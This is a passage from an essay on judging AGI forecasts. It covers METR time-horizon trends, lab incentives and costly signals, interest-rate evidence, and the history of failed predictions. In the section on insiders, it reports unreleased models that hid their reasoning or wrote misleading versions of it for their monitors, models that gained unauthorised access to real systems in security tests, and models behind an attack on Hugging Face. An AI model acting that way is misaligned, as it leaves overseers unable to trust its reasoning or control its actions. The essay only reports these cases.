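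Meanwhile, companies had begun to train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which reinforced the reasoning that led to correct ones. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this type, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up and found them in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Another test, which gave models no outside tools, showed no similar speed-up, though Epoch had little earlier data for comparison. The timing and subjects of the speed-up suggest that the new training was a cause.

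The ARC-AGI-3 results for Astra separate the factors better because the model stayed the same throughout. With the standard harness, going from low to maximum reasoning effort more than tripled its score. OpenAI's adapter, which preserves earlier context, raised the low-effort score even more, to 98%. Scale may still have been necessary, though, because a small model might not have been able to use the extra thinking or memory.

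| Ingredient | On de Freitas's list in 2022? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger models, more compute | Yes | Better models, but no very large jumps from the biggest runs by August 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably, as part of "on/offline" | Faster gains in programming and mathematics |
| Longer thinking at run time | Not directly, though he wanted faster output | Large gains for Astra on unfamiliar games |
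| Memory | Yes | Even larger gains on the same games |
| Tools | No | Models that run code and check proofs by computer |

De Freitas was wrong about what the next four years would require if "scale" means making the same kind of model bigger and training it on more text. But "scale" could also mean working through a list of engineering problems with ever more compute, and in that sense he was largely right about the direction. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning are both ways of using compute, and memory was on his list. This broader reading is fairer because he named those problems in the thread, but it also makes his claim much less surprising.

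The use of tools reopens De Freitas's argument with Marcus about symbols. When a model writes a proof in Lean, a conventional program checks the logic, and Marcus could say that this is the symbolic machinery he had wanted. De Freitas could answer that the network learned to write Lean without anyone building logic into it. Both would be right about the facts. De Freitas's larger prediction, that solving these problems will lead to AGI, is still unsettled.

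### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
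2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs the model on each task six times.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

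One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, rather than all being near 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

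*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) overstates this considerably, since 27 hours is less than three and a half working days. Still, 27 hours is far longer than the horizon of about an hour that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in early 2025.

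The 27-hour figure is less reliable than the rate of growth. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous set of tasks. In that set, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the newest set are also estimates. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR revised its set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

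ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if those times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. The chart's early growth from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

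Still, the trend has been a fairly good forecast. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March she thought this was much too low. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had just estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her first forecast. The tasks had changed, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that one noisy estimate is a poor reason to abandon a long trend.

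### From 27 hours to a working year

To extend the trend, divide the target by the current horizon, work out how many doublings that takes, and multiply by the doubling time:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 27)

A working month of 167 hours is 6.2 times the current horizon, or 2.6 doublings, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times, or 6.2 doublings. The slower rate in this table is METR's rounded figure for 2019 to 2025.

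| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | About 9 months, or August 2027 | About 18 months, or May 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | About 22 months, or September 2028 | About 43 months, or mid-2030 |

The result depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times lower, each target would be reached 1.2 doublings later, or about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. Choosing the slower rate roughly doubles the wait. Someone who wants to challenge the conclusion should therefore focus more on whether the recent pace will last than on the 27-hour figure.

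Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people often post the chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff. METR doesn't make that claim, and it warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and the times it records for humans are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project.

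### What the sum leaves out

**Reliability.** Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Requiring 80% success adds two doublings to each target, or 7 to 14 months. Requiring 99% adds more than six doublings, or about two to four years. METR says it cannot measure a 99% horizon accurately without many more very short tasks, so the 99% estimate rests on a guess about the shape of the curve. Work that is right only half the time can still be valuable when someone can easily check it, as with a proof in Lean.

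**Tasks that are hard to score.** Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment that METR added in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are still too few results to fit a doubling time.

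OpenAI's records of its own staff's work give a better idea of the gap between tidy tasks and real ones. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed these shares of research tasks without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

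Fitting a curve of METR's type to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The October horizon is roughly a tenth of 27 hours, but the horizon doubled about every five months, which is between the two rates in the extrapolation. The 80% horizon rose only slightly, from about 13 minutes to 17. These are rough calculations from four numbers, and the 80% figures rely on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table.

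They help to explain a dispute about the trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal data with METR-style estimates he reconstructed from other test scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He concluded that AI is improving much more slowly in real work than the forecasts assume. His conclusion looks right for work that must succeed most of the time. But at 50% success, OpenAI's figures show that the horizon for real work started much lower and grew quickly. Staff may also have given agents harder problems as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

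The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

**Physical work and other fields.** METR's main trend comes from software, so it is not evidence about when robots will be able to nurse patients or repair roofs. METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of computer work, from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's but grows at the same rate, it will reach software's current level in about two years at the faster rate and four at the slower one. If it grows more slowly, the wait could be very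 long.

**Compute and money.** Some of the recent growth may come from a change that companies cannot repeat. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute gets a fiftyfold increase without buying more chips. After that, it can at most double the share, and further growth has to come from more chips or better methods. Running AI agents is also expensive. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

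**AI that speeds up AI research** could make progress faster than the trend predicts. METR studied this effect at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine the case properly.

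The 3.6-month doubling time already includes the help that AI has given so far, so adding it again would count it twice. The forecast depends on whether that help keeps growing. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the trend would reach a working year in about 17 months instead of 22. If each took 10% longer, because of shortages or harder problems, it would take about 29. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

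### What happened to the doubters' arguments

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) that included a survey of researchers. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to Teun van der Weij, who posted the results on LessWrong, 475 people responded, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked at companies. TechSpot described the question more narrowly, as being about adding computing power and data to current models. The original wording covered every current approach, which by March 2025 included reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

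This makes it harder to defend the majority view by saying that the later gains came from new methods. When the report appeared, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and AI had not yet solved any of the famous mathematical problems it solved in 2026. The results since then should lower anyone's confidence in the 76%. They do not refute it, because the respondents were predicting whether current approaches would reach AGI, and a model can prove great theorems and still fail at ordinary office work. The figure also does not measure how long it might take to find a missing idea.

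Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because de Freitas had named him as an ally in 2022. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that the first stage of training, on ever more text, would end because there is only one internet. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling, and that models generalised much worse than people. His first argument has held up quite well, since companies did turn to other kinds of training. But progress did not slow, so running short of text turned out to be a poor reason to expect a halt. The evidence on generalisation is mixed. Astra learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people when it could keep its earlier context, but it made basic mistakes in Epoch's research tasks.

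LeCun's doubts in March 2025 rested partly on his 2023 argument that a language model produces its answer one token at a time, so small errors should pile up until long answers go wrong. If a model had a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, it would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. This part of his case now looks weak, because models that can do a day's programming are clearly not failing in this way. They can run their code, find mistakes and correct them, so an error at one step is often not fatal.

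He also argued that text alone teaches too little about the physical world. METR's software tasks barely test knowledge of the physical world, so even a time horizon of a full working year on them would not prove him wrong.

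## Ask what the speaker gains and what the speaker can see

Much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving is held by the companies that build it, so outsiders often have to rely on what lab leaders tell them. These leaders have used models that the public will not see for months, so ignoring their claims would discard information. But the belief that human-level AI is near also helps them raise money, hire and lobby.

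### What the speakers gain

The most obvious interest is money. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) puts the valuation at $1.5 trillion by the time the shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so buyers were paying roughly 22 times annual revenue. That price makes sense only if they expect a great deal of growth, and a belief that AI will soon do most paid work helps to justify it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that some existing shareholders also planned to sell, and they gained directly from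 a high price. OpenAI has a similar interest, since Fortune was already treating the two companies as rivals to reach the stock market first.

The belief that AGI is close also helps a lab recruit. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that he took deep learning seriously partly because his smartest friends from college had gone into it, which he called "a very strong signal". A researcher who can work anywhere will probably prefer the lab where AGI seems most likely to be built. The claim is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because it attracts the people who might build AGI.

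Speakers can also gain politically. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed (the Senate later struck it out). At the Stargate announcement, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said "AGI is coming very, very soon". Warnings of danger can serve a company too. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has proposed limits on the pace of AI development but will not adopt most of them alone. This position fits both a company that fears losing to a less careful rival and one that only wants to protect its lead.

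Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which earns its money when customers buy its chips, whether or not AGI follows. Its sales over the next few years therefore depend more on whether customers believe in AGI than on whether they are right. Huang was more careful about AGI in August, when investors could question him, than on X eleven days later, though a single comparison proves little.

### The AGI terms between OpenAI and Microsoft

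For several years, OpenAI had a contractual stake in what counted as AGI. Its original partnership gave Microsoft exclusive rights that would have ended when OpenAI achieved AGI, as *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* explains. OpenAI's own board was to decide when that had happened. Under a later agreement, which leaked, the test was whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it measures something else. A fairly ordinary chatbot might earn that much from advertisements, and a system that could do any job might earn much less if competitors sold one just as good.

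The companies changed the terms again in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until the panel agreed that AGI had arrived, so a successful declaration would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue.

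In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which the payments run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), who compared the two statements, reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

Brockman said "I do think we're there" a little over four months later. He had less reason to exaggerate than he would have had in March, because the contract no longer rewarded a declaration. But OpenAI could also now say that AGI had arrived with little consequence, because no panel had to agree and Microsoft had much less reason to object.

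The amendment is also weak evidence about what OpenAI expected. If OpenAI was confident of passing the panel within a year or so, it gave up something valuable by agreeing to pay through 2030 regardless. It may have doubted that the panel would agree so soon. It may also have thought the cap and the freedom to sell its models through other cloud companies were worth more.

### What insiders can see

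GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. For about seven months, OpenAI's staff were using a model that outsiders knew nothing about. Any outsider who argued that autumn about what language models could not do had older evidence than the staff did. Brockman says it was obvious from the first conversation that GPT-4 would change the world.

He also admits that he failed to predict that people would love GPT-3.5, the weaker model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use it, and by then the staff could see only its flaws. Inside knowledge was a good guide to what the next model could do but not to how the public would respond, which is a reason to trust lab leaders more on abilities than on jobs or economic growth.

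If a company's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, insiders are seeing horizons about 3.2 times as long. That would be about 86 hours, or two working weeks, instead of METR's 27 hours. This is a big difference in what a model can do, but it puts insiders only six months ahead on the same trend. That head start can explain why an insider says 2028 and an outsider says early 2029, but not why one says 2028 and the other 2045. A gap that wide has to come from different views about whether the trend will last or what counts as AGI, and insiders have much less of an advantage on those questions.

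*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) is the most detailed recent account of unreleased models. More than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had found difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Sources said some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer thought the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted training to stop.

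Outsiders can see parts of this. An unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The companies did not dispute the gap in their replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The sources had some reason to keep quiet, since many AI employees own shares and this story could have lowered their value. But anonymity protected them, and because of it readers can't find out which models each of them had used. Two dozen people from companies with thousands of employees are not a representative sample, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The account is strong evidence that the companies have more capable models than the public ones. It is weaker evidence that any of them privately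 has human-level AI, because a model can be hard to control without being good at most kinds of work. Mills also reports that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, though that is a higher standard than AGI.

People with the same access to a company's internal models still disagree. Brockman thought in September that OpenAI had reached human-level AI, while Sam Altman estimated that it would get there at the end of the year. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, reportedly said 20% of the distance remained, which is hard to convert into a date because the last fifth of a project can take longer than the rest. Different definitions may account for some of the disagreement, but if seeing the internal models were enough to settle the question, the three should agree.

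### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information, but that it carries less as the interests of speaker and listener move apart. A costly signal is more credible. Michael Spence's 1973 work on job applicants supplies the condition:

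cost of the signal if the claim is true < gain from being believed < cost of the signal if the claim is false

When this holds, only people whose claim is true have a reason to send the signal. The difference between the two costs matters more than their size, because an expensive signal that costs the same whether the claim is true or false mainly shows that the speaker can afford it.

A speaker risks almost nothing by making a remark on a podcast. Altman faced no obvious penalty for telling Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI and then taking it back. Such a remark shows what the speaker wants listeners to think. It is more useful if it includes a date, because people can remind the speaker of it later.

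False statements are riskier for a company in a securities filing. American law makes a company and its directors liable to investors for important falsehoods in a registration statement, and the usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. The regulator does not vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's filing states, but the liability is a good reason to believe the company's admissions of fact. Anthropic admitted in the filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

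Lists of risks in share-offering filings deserve less weight. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, but hardly ever over one it listed that never happened, so lawyers have good reason to add more. Anthropic's list was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills calls the warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and mentions the threat to humanity only briefly. The length of the list does little to show which of them is right.

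Comparing the filing with what the same people say elsewhere is more informative. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September he warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. The warnings that reporters quote from the filing state that AI "could" cause such harm, but give neither a probability nor a date. Amodei may well believe his own numbers, since any lawyer would have advised leaving them out of the filing, but the filing doesn't confirm them.

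One statement in the filing bears more directly on how close human-level AI is. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Telling investors this is good evidence that Anthropic means to try, but not that the plan will work.

A company's warning about its own product may not hurt its business, although people often find such warnings especially credible because they assume it does. Anthropic published its warnings on 26 October and completed the largest share sale in history less than four weeks later. A statement that a product might endanger humanity also implies that the product is extremely powerful. In *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, Turner (2026) gets much that impression from the filing, though he also quotes Anthropic's admission that limiting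 AI's harms is partly "in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

Some positions do cost money. The American government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, a decision that Anthropic is still fighting in court. The refusal shows that the company meant what it said about those uses, but it has no bearing on when AGI will arrive.

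Jacob Coxon's resignation is more relevant. He had spent three years on the first stage of training models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he quit over the risks and left the industry, when Anthropic was about to go public, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He gave up a well-paid career and possibly shares, so he was almost certainly sincere. His sincerity doesn't show that he was right, and most colleagues who had seen the same models stayed.

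Spending on data centres is the costliest signal. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing one obligation could trigger defaults on others. Sarma and colleagues count such investment among the more informative inputs to a forecast because the investors have something to lose.

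The $800 billion in commitments equals about 12 years of Anthropic's revenue at the current rate, so the company must expect to grow a lot. But its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing, and four more quarters like that would bring it to almost $300 billion a year. The commitments could therefore pay off if AI became a very widely used tool but still fell well short of people at many jobs. Much of the money at risk also belongs to investors, so the spending is weaker evidence of what executives privately believe than its size suggests.

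### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 to look at bond prices, where people who are wrong lose money. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they start from the reasons people have to save. Someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has little need to save today, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. In both cases people save less and want to borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The standard formula is:

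r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. ρ measures people's impatience, including the chance that they die before they can spend the money, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and expected growth is 2%, then r is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, the kind of change the three economists have in mind, r would be 31%.

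Nobody is certain, though, and uncertainty matters a good deal here. Suppose that growth may jump from 2% to 30% in ten years' time. On the same assumptions, a 30-year bond would pay:

| Chance that growth jumps | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The yield rises slowly at first because savers still have to save for the case in which nothing happens. A chance that humanity dies out in ten years has almost the same effect, except that nobody would lend if extinction were certain.

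When Chow and his co-authors first made the argument, the real yield on 30-year American government bonds was about 1.5%, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. In 2025 the yield was around 2.5%. In this simple model, a one-point increase corresponds to about a one-in-four chance of transformative AI, but only if AI caused the whole increase. Government borrowing and central banks also move yields. These yields are therefore hard to reconcile with near-certainty that AI will soon transform the economy, but they barely count against a 20% chance of it.

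There are several objections. Bond traders may not have thought much about AI, just as they were slow to think about Covid in early 2020. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more now, which would push rates down. Human-level AI might also arrive without producing growth anywhere near 30%, in which case low rates would not be evidence against it. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the link more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and found that long-term yields typically fell after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should have risen.

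### The sceptics' interests, and what motive proves

Sceptics should face the same questions. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI around models of the physical world, so he now gains if investors decide that language models are a dead end. But he had held that view for years while Meta was spending heavily on language models, so the new company can't be the reason for it. Ilya Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which has far less compute than OpenAI and would benefit from an "age of research" in which ideas matter more than scale. Gary Marcus has books, a newsletter and a long public record to protect. Hanna and Bender's essay ends with a reading list that includes their own book, *The AI Con*.

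Most sceptics also lack the inside view. In June 2025, Hanna and Bender described ChatGPT as a program that is good at one thing, predicting words from other words. That description is a poor guide to models that now find mathematical proofs and operate ordinary office software. They are right to ask who benefits from talk of AGI, and the $100 billion test supports their complaint that definitions suit the companies' finances. But knowing who benefits does not help anyone find out what the models can do.

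A claim can be true even if the speaker gains from making it. OpenAI stood to gain from announcing that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but a computer checked the proof, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI. Motive matters when readers have to take the speaker's word. It should lower the weight of a claim when the evidence is secret, when the speaker chooses the definition and judges the result, or when the speaker would lose nothing by being wrong. Altman's estimate that OpenAI will declare AGI internally by the end of the year has all three problems.

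It helps to ask whether the speaker would have made the same claim if it were false. Huang probably would have announced AGI in September either way, and if so, his announcement isn't evidence that AGI has arrived. It isn't evidence against it either, though people who distrust the industry quite often treat such announcements that way.

The most useful sources can see the unreleased models and gain nothing from what others believe about them. Very few sources meet both conditions, though METR came close with its heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. That independence wouldn't help much unless the companies also gave the institutions access to their unreleased models.

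## Compare the long record of predictions

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the earliest dates they gave passed long ago without it. Anyone can examine this record, unlike the companies' unreleased models. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

### The perceptron, 1958

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images. In 1958 a short article in *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, said it would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Conversation's *We've been here before* quotes the line.

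Rosenblatt later complained about the coverage. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962), he compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and said the perceptron was a model of the brain, not an invention for recognising patterns. But he had encouraged them by writing in his laboratory's magazine that people were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958).

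His evidence was a mathematical theory, which he had checked with simulations on an IBM 704 computer. The theory predicted that a small perceptron, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would identify a new one correctly 85% of the time. He admitted in the same article that this version, left without an experimenter's help, ended up giving the same answer to everything. Reporters were mainly to blame for the distortion of de Freitas's thread, but in 1958 the researcher himself went well beyond his results in his opening paragraph.

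Machines can now do the first four things on the Navy's list, using neural networks descended from the perceptron. The prediction as quoted has no date, so it was decades early rather than plainly false.

### Simon and Minsky

In a 1960 paper on whether machines would manage corporations, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often misdate this prediction to 1965. Langlois (2002) discusses the paper at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*.

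Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their originals for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. But even if machines were better at everything, people would still have a comparative advantage in the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. The context makes Simon's forecast about employment more moderate, and that forecast was quite good for 1980, but his sentence about what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

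Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A more famous quotation attributed to him is much less reliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had thought at the time that AI would take between four and 400 years, though Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981. The Conversation still presents the *Life* prediction as Minsky's own. The 1967 sentence is better evidence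 of overconfidence because its source is not in doubt.

Muehlhauser's collection also includes the forecasts of I. J. Good, a mathematician who expected intelligent machines to design better ones:

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can | 1980 | Missed |
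| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, or about 1995 | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | A machine far surpasses any person intellectually | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

Good's central date moved from 1978 to 1994 between 1962 and 1970, so it receded by two years for every year that passed.

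### Why the optimists were wrong

Many early researchers believed that great chess playing required the core of human intelligence, so building a program that mastered chess would solve most of the problem of creating human-level AI. Many also thought psychologists would soon work out how people think. Their programs worked only on carefully simplified problems, and the number of possibilities to search exploded on larger ones.

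Early AI researchers also badly underestimated the computing power they would need. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

Some people saw the difficulties at the time. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listened to Minsky's bets on what the 704 would eventually do and asked, "Will I live so long?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though he admits he had 50 years of hindsight. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with 1960s methods, so anyone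 who took the phrase literally would have drawn the wrong lesson about later machines.

### What Armstrong and Sotala counted

A few famous mistakes could give a misleading picture of the whole record, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The Singularity Institute, an AI-risk research group now called MIRI, had collected the predictions. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to one year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

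The most common prediction was that AGI was 16 to 25 years away. This was the answer in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). Predictions often differed by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts were indistinguishable from everyone else. They had expected poor results, because people become good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right, and AGI forecasters get almost no such feedback.

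They also found the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and suggested that newer ones might share the same biases. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the failed group leaves out nearly all the long-range forecasts. A prediction made in 1990 for 2050, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument. Kurzweil and Good were in both groups. Goertzel, an AGI researcher, counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted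 as an expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

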